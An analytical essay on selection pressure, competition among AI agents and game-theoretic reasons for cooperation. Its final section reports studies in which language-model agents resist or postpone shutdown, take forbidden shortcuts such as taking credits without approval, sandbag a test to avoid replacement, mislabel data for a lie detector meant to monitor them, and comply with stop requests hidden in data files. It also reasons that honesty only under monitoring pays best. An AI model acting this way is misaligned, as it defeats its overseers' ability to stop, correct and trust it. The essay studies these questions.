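In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined minds that can copy themselves and edit their own design. Some of them, which he called *eudaemonic* agents, spend part of their time on things like music, conversation and play. Others do only what helps them earn and reproduce. Human hobbies may have survived partly because they showed potential mates and allies how clever or healthy someone was. Bostrom worried that if future minds had easier ways to prove their abilities, hobbies would only be a disadvantage, and the agents that kept them might dwindle.

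Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the argument to firms, armies and governments. In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until food runs short. One sect gives up art to forage, so fewer of its members starve, and after some generations no rat on the island makes art.

Alexander also asks why this hasn't already happened to everything people value. He suggests that resources are sometimes plentiful, that bodies have physical limits, that people can coordinate, and that competition often rewards satisfying people. A coffee plantation, for example, has to please its customers and keep its pickers. He expects technology to weaken most of these restraints. Once a robot can pick coffee, the owner no longer has to care what the pickers want. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that Alexander's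 list is incomplete. Another restraint is that few markets are as competitive as the rats' island, and a firm with a patent or loyal customers can show a good deal of kindness and still survive.

### Weaker rules, more options

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI. He imagines companies giving their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side constraints. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and can also break the law when that is safe and profitable, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a system that has become embedded in a firm's daily work is more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off.

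Neither system has to want to spread. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whatever the motive. He says the term often applies when an AI automates someone's job, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies it to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. If most ways of being useful count as selfish, it is unsurprising that selection favours selfish AIs. The more worrying claim, that selection favours deception and lawbreaking, needs separate support.

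Evolution has also produced cooperation, as when vampire bats share blood with group members that have failed to feed. But Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour won't protect people. Returning favours benefits an agent only while the other side has favours to offer, and he thinks people will eventually have little that AIs need. A tendency to help relatives would lead AIs to help other AIs, since people are more closely related to cows than to any AI.

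This is a good reply for a world in which AIs no longer need people. Until then, people largely decide which systems to copy, and their choices can favour quite different traits. Dogs have met the conditions for evolution by selection (variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction) for thousands of years, and people bred them to be much friendlier than wolves. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI spread, but adds that *appearing* useful helps too. An AI that tells users what they want to hear may attract more users than one that corrects their mistakes.

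### Growing at 10% or 9.9%

How quickly competition removes a value depends on what the value costs. Suppose two groups of agents start out equal in size. The Expanders reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year. The Gardeners grow by 9.9%, because they spend a little on gardens. After *t* years, the Expanders are larger by a factor of

(1.10/1.099)^t

which reaches 2 after about 760 years. The next table shows what happens if gardens cost more.

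| Gardeners' yearly growth | Years until the Expanders are twice as large | Expanders' size by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | about 760 | more than 10³¹ times |
| 9% | 76 | about 1,400 times |
| 5% | 15 | about 4 times |

The growth in the top row is impossible, because Expanders that began as one kilogram of machinery would end up heavier than ten suns. Both groups would run out of materials long before the small difference in growth did the Gardeners much harm. But if gardens halve the Gardeners' growth, the Gardeners fall badly behind within a human generation.

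The Gardeners can also close the gap completely by waiting to make gardens. If they reinvest everything for 760 years, they grow by 10% a year like the Expanders, and the two groups end up the same size. The Gardeners can then turn all they have into gardens. If they care only about the total amount of garden, they have good reason to wait anyway, because at 10% a year each unit they reinvest today becomes 117 units in fifty years.

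### Spreading first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who has written about AI and the far future, used this idea to argue that agents with other values could settle the universe almost as fast as agents without them. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land.

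A Eudaimonian probe has to carry one extra instruction, to start creating happy lives once the most distant reachable galaxies have been settled. The probe already needs engines, shielding, factories and an enormous store of data, so Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. At that rate, by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than an unlucky supernova.

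Shulman pointed out that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so even a trillionth can't keep adding up as it would if there were always more space to settle. He also noted that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so the instruction needn't mutate as genes do. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that the strategy could work but thought it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is different from finding a person with that much patience.

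If the Locusts can attack settled systems, the Eudaimonians may have to keep devoting resources to weapons after the expansion ends, and the happy lives they postponed may never come. Shulman thought the distances between stars made this less of a problem, and that the Eudaimonians could at least use up their resources before the attackers arrived.

His argument also covers only values that an agent can wait to act on. The Gardeners can plant later, but an agent committed to not stealing can't make up for 760 years of theft by being honest afterwards. An agent also can't wait that long to care for people who are alive now. The argument therefore gives the least reason to expect the side constraints in Hendrycks's example to survive, since they apply during the competition itself.

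### Copying the other side's strategy

A strategy-stealing argument proves that the second player can't have a winning strategy in some games, such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* applies a similar idea to people and AI. Suppose *unaligned* AI, which doesn't want what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy the AI's strategy for gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should expect to end up with 99% of the total. Christiano credits this argument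 to Jessica Taylor.

Because people and an unaligned AI want different things, the argument rests on Christiano's assumption that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, people have a similar strategy that gains them as much *flexible influence*. This is influence they can use for whatever they later decide they want. Instrumental convergence makes the assumption more plausible. If money, knowledge and computing power help with almost any goal, agents with good goals can gather them just as well as agents with bad ones.

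Christiano treats the assumption as something for researchers to make true, and he describes several ways it could fail:

- **Alignment:** If people can't build AI that is both capable and on their side, they can't copy strategies that depend on superhuman thinking.
- **Human fragility:** People need food, air and safety. An AI that needs none of these can threaten to make the planet uninhabitable, and people can't usefully make the same threat in return.
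- **Persuasion:** An AI may be able to talk people out of their values more easily than they can talk it out of its own.
- **Recklessness:** An agent that minds less about destroying everything can take bigger risks and drive a harder bargain.
- **Short-term aims:** Many people care about their own lives more than about the distant future, so they may spend what an AI would invest.

Only the last of these is much like the Gardeners' problem. In the other cases, people lose because of what they are or what they can't build, and they would lose even if they invested everything they had. The assumption can also fail when people with different values compete. If AI is better at raising profits than at improving friendships, say because profits are easier to measure, people who care mostly about money will gain influence faster. Even if the assumption holds, it only lets people keep roughly the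 share they started with, which does little for those who have already handed over most of their resources.

### Whether competition favours intelligence

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues instead that a mind that keeps improving itself among rivals is unlikely to stay bound to a goal as narrow as making paperclips. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it predicts that the winners will be agents whose goals lead directly to more intelligence, wider options and a better understanding of the world. Land reached much the same conclusion, which the essay defends mainly as a claim about selection.

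The essay argues that a paperclip maximiser must do work that a rival seeking capability for its own sake can skip. It must keep its concept of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes completely, go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable.

The outcome then depends on how large this disadvantage is, and the essay gives no estimate. Shulman's argument suggests it could be tiny. A paperclip maximiser could store a description of paperclips, expand as fast as any other agent, and work out exactly what counts as a paperclip when it was ready to make them. Refusing new motives might be a larger disadvantage, but the agent could often adopt a rival's better methods and keep its own goal.

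Agents that value intelligence for its own sake will also, sooner or later, use resources on something that doesn't help them expand, such as a theorem, just as the Gardeners use theirs on gardens. Competition favours whatever spreads, so it favours intelligence only as long as intelligence helps an agent spread. One reader of the essay points out that ants are hugely successful without being clever, and suggests that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That may be true, but people have become far more intelligent than ants without replacing them.

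The author concedes a good deal. The essay doesn't predict that superintelligent AI would be kind or would spare people, and it accepts that a crude system could do enormous damage before any of this mattered. It also lists observations that would count against it:

- More capable models keep their literal training targets even when their picture of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect the goals they started with and don't drift towards widening their options.
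- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs.
- A single dominant agent locks in a narrow goal before competition can remove it.

Few authors provide such a list, and it is useful, though one sympathetic reader had trouble making the view concrete enough to bet on. Most of the items also concern how values change within an agent. Only contests between agents with different goals would test the claim about selection directly, and they would have to last long enough for small disadvantages to show.

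### What selection needs

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These are enough for selection to favour *something*. For it to remove a particular value, the conditions have to be more specific:

- **Variation:** Some agents hold the value and others don't, or hold it less strongly.
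- **Inheritance:** An agent's successors tend to hold it to about the same degree.
- **Lasting competition:** Agents that spread faster keep displacing slower ones for long enough to matter.
- **A real cost:** Holding the value makes an agent spread more slowly.

Hendrycks cites the *Price equation*, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next and contains nothing specific to biology. If *z* is the trait and *w* is the number of successors an agent leaves, then

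change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average of *w*, and Δz is the average difference between an agent and its successors. The covariance is negative if agents with more of the trait leave fewer successors.

In the example of the careful and careless robots, *z* is 1 for a careful robot and 0 for a careless one, and the two kinds start in equal numbers. Careful robots leave 1.5 successors a year and careless ones leave 2, so w̄ is 1.75 and the covariance is −0.125. The first term is about −0.07, and the careful robots' share falls from 50% to 43% in the first year. But if engineers retrain one in eight of the careless robots' successors each year to be careful, the second term is +0.07 and the share stays at 50%.

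Hendrycks is right that inheritance doesn't require exact copying. Developers reuse designs, data and training environments, and agents may also imitate one another, which is one way cheating can spread. But developers can also change a model's traits by retraining it, which breeders can't usually do with animals, so a value that becomes less common in the market needn't keep declining. The danger is that competition also affects developers. If retraining careless robots reduces sales, firms that skip it will grow faster than firms that do it.

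AI agents vary less than their number suggests. A million copies of one model have the same learned parameters, so they differ mainly in their instructions and surroundings, and a developer can replace them all at once. Hendrycks expects more variety as companies and armies adapt agents to their own purposes. He also expects AIs to take over more of the design of their successors, which would leave people less able to correct what those successors inherit.

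How much a value disadvantages an agent is harder to judge, and it may not be a disadvantage at all. A hospital might pay extra for an agent that never falsifies a record. Hendrycks's best historical evidence is the move from chess programs like Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to learned systems that perform better but are much harder to understand. The move shows that developers will give up a safety property for better performance. But transparency was a feature of those programs rather than a value they held, so the example is weaker evidence about whether honest agents would lose to dishonest ones.

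### One dominant agent, or enforced rules

Bostrom's *What is a singleton?* (2006) defines a *singleton* as a world order in which a single agency, such as a world government or a superintelligent machine, makes the decisions at the highest level. It argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve, and that it could be good, bad or neutral. A singleton would end selection among top-level agents by ending the competition between them. The winner could then pursue whatever goals it had, whether it was a Gardener or a paperclip maximiser.

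*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this kind of lock-in the real crux. It argues that even a dominant agent still has to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. That would require a lot of intelligence, but only as a means to the agent's final goal. The agent would have no obvious reason to drop that goal, especially if it could check its copies for errors as Shulman's probes do. If one agent wins early, its values at that point may matter more than any that competition would have favoured later.

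Enforced agreements could protect other values without a single ruler. Suppose breaking the law lets an agent grow by 12% a year instead of 10%, and each year the authorities catch and shut down a fraction *d* of lawbreakers. Law-abiding agents then grow faster if

1.12 × (1 − d) < 1.10

which holds if *d* is above about 1.8%. When the gain from lawbreaking is small, even modest enforcement can reverse the direction of selection. Unfortunately, the agents that Hendrycks worries about break the law only when they expect to get away with it, so catching even 2% of them a year may be difficult.

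The rules also have to cover nearly everyone. Alexander points out that a community that shuts out harmful competition still has to compete with everyone outside it. If agents with 90% of all resources follow the rules and grow by 10% a year, while the rest ignore them and grow by 12%, the outsiders will control half of all resources in about 120 years. The majority would have plenty of time to bring the outsiders under the rules, but its advantage would shrink each year it waited.

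## Reasons an instrumental reasoner has to limit itself

Agents that could trust one another would have less need for enforced rules. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that this gives even a completely selfish agent a reason to stop maximising in some of its dealings, and he built a theory of morality on the idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In 1967 he had written that considerations of advantage could never by themselves justify accepting a real disadvantage, but in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) he said flatly that he had been wrong.

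### One deal, made once

Suppose two companies use AI agents to buy supplies, and the agents agree to swap price information. Each agent can send its real figures or worthless ones. Its only goal is to save its own company money, and how much it saves depends on what both agents do.

| | The other sends real figures | The other sends junk |
|---|---|---|
| Send real figures | 3 | 0 |
| Send junk | 5 | 1 |

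This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Sending junk saves 5 instead of 3 if the other agent doesn't send junk, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. Two agents that each pick the better option therefore save 1 each, when they could have saved 3 each.

Gauthier thinks each agent did the best it could given what the other did, and can fairly blame the other's choice for the result, so this alone doesn't show that either made a mistake. He looks for the mistake in the kind of agent each one is, because that affects how others will treat it. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the better option, so an agent that recognises one will send it junk. A *constrained maximiser* sends real figures if it expects the other to do the same and the deal is reasonably fair. Otherwise it sends junk. When two constrained maximisers recognise each other, they save 3 each.

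Suppose that an agent's partner is a constrained maximiser, and that constrained maximisers always recognise one another. If the agent is one too, it gets 3. If it is a straightforward maximiser, its partner detects this with probability *d* and sends junk, which leaves the agent with 1. Otherwise the partner sends real figures and the agent gets 5. It can therefore expect

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 5 = 5 − 4d

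which is less than 3 if *d* is above 1/2. So once others detect cheats more than half the time, an agent that cares only about savings does better with a disposition to forgo some of them. The argument doesn't depend on reputation, since it works even if the agent will face only one such choice in its life.

Constrained maximisers may also fail to spot a cheat, and then they get 0. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) adds this error to Gauthier's model. With the payoffs above, suppose constrained maximisers make up a share *c* of the agents one might meet, and each detects cheats with probability *d*. An agent then does better as a constrained maximiser if *d* is above (1 + c)/(1 + 3c).

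| Share of constrained maximisers | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 91% |

A lone constrained maximiser among cheats can't gain, because it has nobody to cooperate with. Mintoff therefore states Gauthier's conclusion on the condition that enough of the others are disposed to cooperate and that they know enough about one another's dispositions. Franssen also argues that Gauthier's argument works only for a single rational agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. If the others also choose their dispositions, the share *c* depends on their choices, so nobody can take it as given.

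### Whether it is rational to keep the deal

Suppose the partner's real figures have already arrived. The agent can still send junk and save 5 instead of 3. It got the figures because it was disposed to cooperate, but now that it has them, cheating seems instrumentally rational. The standard objection to Gauthier is that a disposition can be useful to have without making every act that comes from it rational.

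*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) examines theories that imply people should not follow them. One is the theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself. Someone who always acted on it might do badly, for instance because nobody would trust him. The theory would then imply that he should change his motives, and perhaps believe a different theory. Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory instead. He doesn't count this as a refutation, because the theory gives people an aim and can consistently imply that they should hold a false belief if doing so would serve that aim.

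In one of his examples, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him mad, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but his actions under its influence are still mad.

Gauthier replies with a different test for theories of rationality. According to MacIntosh in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Gauthier holds that the correct theory is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. The purchasing agents get 1 each if they follow a theory that requires cheating and 3 each if they follow one that requires keeping such deals, so only the second theory passes.

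Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this reply by imagining two people on a desert island who can each see exactly how the other is disposed to act. One always carries out his threats, and he tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. Her only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, since he will then see that threatening her is useless. Suppose she does this, but he still threatens to explode the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. If acts that come from the best disposition are rational, it is rational for her to keep the coconut and let him blow them both up.

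Gauthier later narrowed his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he tests whether carrying out a plan leaves the agent better off than it could have expected to be if it had never adopted the plan. Keeping the price deal passes because it yields 3 instead of the 1 the agent would have had without the deal. Ignoring the bomb fails because the islander would have been better off if she had never learned to ignore threats.

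The new test still doesn't compare the 3 with the 5 that the agent could get by cheating now. It is fair to ask why an agent that cares only about savings should judge its options against a past alternative it can no longer choose. Gustafsson made much the same complaint about agents that escape money pumps by remembering what they turned down. If "rational" means choosing the best means available at the moment of acting, Parfit is right. But trustworthy agents are still possible on his view, and becoming one is even rational when the benefits are large enough. For predicting what AI agents will do, this matters more than whether their later honesty counts as rational.

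### Agents that others can inspect

Gauthier treated it as an empirical question whether people can recognise one another's dispositions well enough. Software might do better, since one program can in principle read another's code before dealing with it. A very simple trustworthy program sends real figures only to programs whose code is identical to its own. Two copies will cooperate even if they meet only once. An altered copy will get junk in return, which protects against copies changed to cheat but also rules out cooperation with copies changed harmlessly.

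A more flexible program would have to predict what the other one will do. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* points out that complete transparency of this kind is impossible. If one program does whatever it predicts the other will do, and the other does the opposite of what it predicts, they can't both predict correctly. The paper does offer a consistent model of partial transparency that leads to conditional cooperation. It also argues that evolution won't provide reliable physical signs of trustworthiness, because cheats would have every reason to copy them. A dishonest program could likewise display honest code while running something else.

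Reading code also reveals little about an agent built on a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a rule about contracts in them. Other parties have to judge the agent by its written reasoning, its record, or tests. A company could test a copy in ten thousand trial deals, which it can't do with a human negotiator. But the results will be misleading if the copy can tell the trials from real business.

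Repeated dealings provide a separate reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that players who meet again can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Suppose each deal has a probability δ of leading to another, and the partner sends real figures until it first receives junk, then junk ever after. Keeping every deal beats cheating from the start if

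3/(1 − δ) > 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds if δ is above 1/2. The chance of another deal has the same threshold as the chance of detection did. But an agent that cooperates for this reason isn't constrained at all. It gives up some savings today for more tomorrow, and it will cheat in any deal that it knows is the last.

### Changing goals to get a contract

A more lasting solution is for the agent to make honouring contracts one of its final goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists this change among the exceptions to goal preservation.

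Suppose the purchasing agent changes its utility function so that breaking a contract subtracts *h*. If its partner has sent real figures, cheating is now worth 5 − *h* and keeping the deal is worth 3, so the agent keeps the deal if *h* is above 2. If its partner can verify the change, and wouldn't have cooperated otherwise, the agent saves 3 instead of 1, so changing its utility function has served its original goal.

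This also avoids Parfit's objection. Once the agent minds breaking contracts, keeping this one best serves its new goals when it acts. Nobody has to argue that a useful disposition makes it rational to act against one's own goals.

As with the vase, a large enough gain outweighs a fixed penalty. With *h* = 3, the agent would break a contract ten times as large as the price deal, because it would gain 20 by cheating. A partner that could read its utility function would refuse the larger contract. So the agent has a reason to choose a penalty that grows with the stakes, or to adopt the kind of side constraint its designers might have built in.

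### Cooks who share a kitchen

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent pursuing one subgoal has a reason not to wreck what its other subgoals need, whether or not it has to win anyone's trust. They imagine someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, she doesn't care if the oven melts. But when she rushes out to buy cocoa powder, she won't smash the eggs on her way, because she needs them for the cake.

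Wentworth and Lorell extend the idea to a chef whose final goal is a restaurant's long-term success. He doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that he might need for any likely dish. He also puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. They think this behavior resembles *corrigibility*, roughly an agent's willingness to let people oversee and correct it.

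Wentworth and Lorell argue that instrumental convergence can even make agents considerate. In a restaurant kitchen, almost every dish needs clean plates and counter space. A chef whose final goal was one particular cake might grab them all, but a chef who bakes the cake for the restaurant's sake leaves them free for his colleagues, and may wipe down a counter for them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that has only instrumental goals, with no final goal above them. It would try not to interfere with what most plans require, so it would mostly stay out of people's way whatever they were trying to do.

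A commenter on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* objects that the chefs already share a final goal, which is enough to explain why they help one another. Wentworth and Lorell accept that such a chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope that avoiding interference with widely useful subgoals would protect outsiders too, but this depends on whose subgoals the agent considers. Another commenter recalls a camping trip where a friend played loud dance music in the middle of the night. The others thought it was harmless because there were no people for hundreds of metres around, but the commenter worried about the squirrels and pigeons.

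The first commenter also predicts that an AI without final goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything, and would guard them from people. The reply is that the AI would build them only in ways that didn't obstruct other plans, and would let others use them. A chef keeps the counter free for his colleagues, but another commenter points out that he doesn't keep the kitchen comfortable for cockroaches. The AI may treat people as the chef treats cockroaches unless something makes it take their plans into account.

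Some of the objections apply even among colleagues. A head chef may stop all the other chefs from cooking by closing the restaurant for renovation, because the restaurant will do better afterwards. When agents have enemies, each subgoal has to withstand sabotage, and the means that work against enemies, such as bombs, tend to destroy much else. One commenter concludes that the argument does not hold for policing and war.

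It is also unclear how an agent with no final goal would choose between plans. One commenter observes that its goals, drawn as a graph, would have to form circles, with the agent wanting A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. That may be possible, but people would still have to decide which circle to build. Another commenter expects fixed constraints either to fail or to paralyse the agent. This commenter thinks a corrigible agent avoids the problem by asking the person it works for when it is unsure, but Wentworth and Lorell's agent may not have such a person.

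### Where the reasons run out

The chef looks after the oven because he still has dishes to bake, and the purchasing agent keeps its deal because it needs the other company's figures. Both would have less reason for restraint if they could manage alone. In the price deal, an agent that gets no cooperation saves 1. If it becomes more capable and can save *s* without help, a disposition to cooperate is worthwhile only if others detect cheats with a probability above 2/(5 − *s*), a threshold that rises as *s* grows.

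| Savings without help | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 or more | cooperating never pays |

An agent close to absolute power would be at the bottom of this table, since it could get nearly everything it wanted without a deal. Even before reaching that position, it might know that its current deal with people was the last it would need. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier concedes that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people too severely disabled to contribute, and his theory would leave out everyone else too if AI stopped needing people.

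The detection rate also depends on who is looking. A very capable AI could be transparent to other AIs but not to people. Gauthier's argument would then give AIs a reason to keep their deals with one another, but not those they made with people. When critics suggested that an egoist could just pretend to be cooperative, Gauthier answered that others might be too good at detecting the pretense, or that the psychological strain might be too great, but there is little reason to expect software to feel that strain.

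An agent may also be able to tell when others can detect cheating. Suppose its partners would detect cheating 90% of the time in half of its deals and 10% of the time in the other half.

| Disposition | Well-monitored deals | Poorly monitored deals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always cheats | 1.4 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Honest only when well monitored | 3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The third disposition earns the most, so any agent that can distinguish the two kinds of deal has an instrumental reason to adopt it. It produces the same behaviour as honesty in well-monitored deals. An agent that had come to value keeping contracts for its own sake would go on sending real figures when nobody could check, and would refuse to remove that value from its own code for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. An agent that was honest only as a policy would abandon it as soon as honesty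 stopped serving its other goals.

Gauthier hoped for an honesty that, "once adopted, can not be cast aside", and he called the choice to become a cooperator the egoist's last act as an egoist. Instrumental reasoning can lead an agent to make that choice if others can examine its goals as well as its conduct. But by its old goals, the agent would do better to adopt a narrower value that lets it break contracts nobody can check and stop cooperating once it no longer needs anybody. Partners who discovered the first exception would refuse to deal with it. They might tolerate the second if they expected to finish their business with the agent while it still needed others, but humanity can't finish its business with AI and leave.

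## Tests for self-preservation and power-seeking in language models

The agents in the arguments so far have whatever goals their inventors gave them, but researchers have to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour. In recent years, they have given models tools, a task and an opportunity to avoid shutdown or take resources the models weren't entitled to, and counted how often the models did so.

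The counts need interpreting because the same behavior can have different causes. Suppose an agent fixing a bug ignores an order to shut down. It may have inferred that it can't fix the bug once it is off, as Omohundro predicted. It may be imitating fictional computers that won't let people switch them off. Or it may be unable to tell whether the shutdown order takes priority over the bug fix.

These explanations lead to different predictions. An agent that reasons from ends to means should stop resisting once resistance no longer helps with its task. An agent that imitates stories should respond to dramatic details, such as a threat of deletion, even if they make no difference to the task. A confused agent should comply when its instructions are clear.

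### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether a shortcut's usefulness affects whether models take it. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can scale services back and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it can tamper with the controls that are about to shut down its machine. Automatic checks of files and logs recorded what each agent did, so the results didn't rely on the agents' own accounts.

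The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, with 210 runs in each. The table shows six of the conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 4 |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
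| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows are good evidence of means-end reasoning. Agents had permission in both conditions, but they took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and only once when it didn't. A vague rule also led to more shortcuts than a clear one, but confusion can't explain most of the cases. The researchers reviewed the 86 runs and confirmed 83 as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 69 of those, the agent had opened the relevant policy before acting, and in 74 it had tried the official route first.

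Even when the official route was blocked, the agents avoided the shortcut in more than four out of five runs. When the budget was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck reduced shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to four. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. The agents that took shortcuts mostly seemed to be bending a rule to finish their task.

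### Orders to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when told to in the middle of programming work. The researchers inserted a message ordering the agent to stop into recordings of agents at work, then had seven models continue from that point. The models could check a signature to confirm that the message came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases on the three sets of recordings. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set.

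In a smaller experiment on the same set, without the signature check, the rate was 47.5% for Qwen and 23%, instead of zero, for Anthropic's Fable 5. So some apparent resistance to shutdown may be doubt about who is asking. That doubt can be useful, because anyone who can put text in front of a model that obeys every stop request can halt its work. When the researchers hid stop requests in data files, where an agent should ignore them, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Fable 5 for only one.

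But in about 61% of the non-compliant responses in recordings of real developers' sessions, the model carried on after confirming that the order was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In all three sets, the models were most likely to comply when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This is what we would expect from means-end reasoning, because a cancelled task gives an agent no reason to keep running.

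An earlier experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, produced much higher rates. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

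Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer by also telling three models how to shut down. All three complied every time, even when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. They also complied whenever the order to shut down came after they had finished the problems.

These results are strong evidence against a powerful desire to survive in those models, but weaker evidence against means-end reasoning. A model with orders to finish a set of problems has a reason to stay on until it finishes, and no such reason afterwards. If someone tells it that shutdown takes priority, it may still see that staying on would help with the maths, but it now has a stronger reason to stop, like the coffee robot that takes the detour because it cares enough about the vase. So the models may have been confused about which of two instructions mattered more, and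 still have used means-end reasoning to carry out one of them effectively.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that wavering between contradictory instructions sounds alarming only because of the test's cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat. They are right that wavering isn't evidence of a wish to survive. But Omohundro's chess robot had no such wish either, and an agent that its operator can't stop is a problem whether or not it wants to survive. Thorstad objects more narrowly that the maths task involved no serious harm, so it doesn't show whether the same models would resist shutdown if carrying on meant a catastrophe.

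### Saving itself or saving its work

The rates are higher when an agent's own future is at stake. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 142 scenarios where what the employer needs is bad for the agent. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent must report faults in its own dose checks, and doing so will get it deactivated. Across 15 models, agents showed what the researchers count as self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

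The definition is broad enough to include agents that protest and then comply, and agents that hand a decision back to the person who delegated it. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43% of its cases, and asking a human before deleting oneself isn't obviously wrong. The scenarios also combine several pressures, and the simulated human goes silent once the agent has to decide. Still, in 70% of the cases the researchers counted, the employer never got the outcome it needed.

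The agents were most reluctant to give up access or computing power. They showed self-preservation in 69% of those runs, and all 15 models did so at least sometimes. Of the results in these tests, this is the closest to the convergent interest in resources that Bostrom described, though the benchmark has only about five basic scenarios for each kind of decision. The agents' reluctance to accept shutdown, which most earlier researchers had studied, ranked near the middle.

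Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in who or what would bear the cost.

| What the researchers counted | When only the agent would lose | In the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling deceptive transcripts used to train a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a human |
| Deliberately failing a knowledge test | 24% if a high score means replacement and deletion | 5% if the score has no such consequence |
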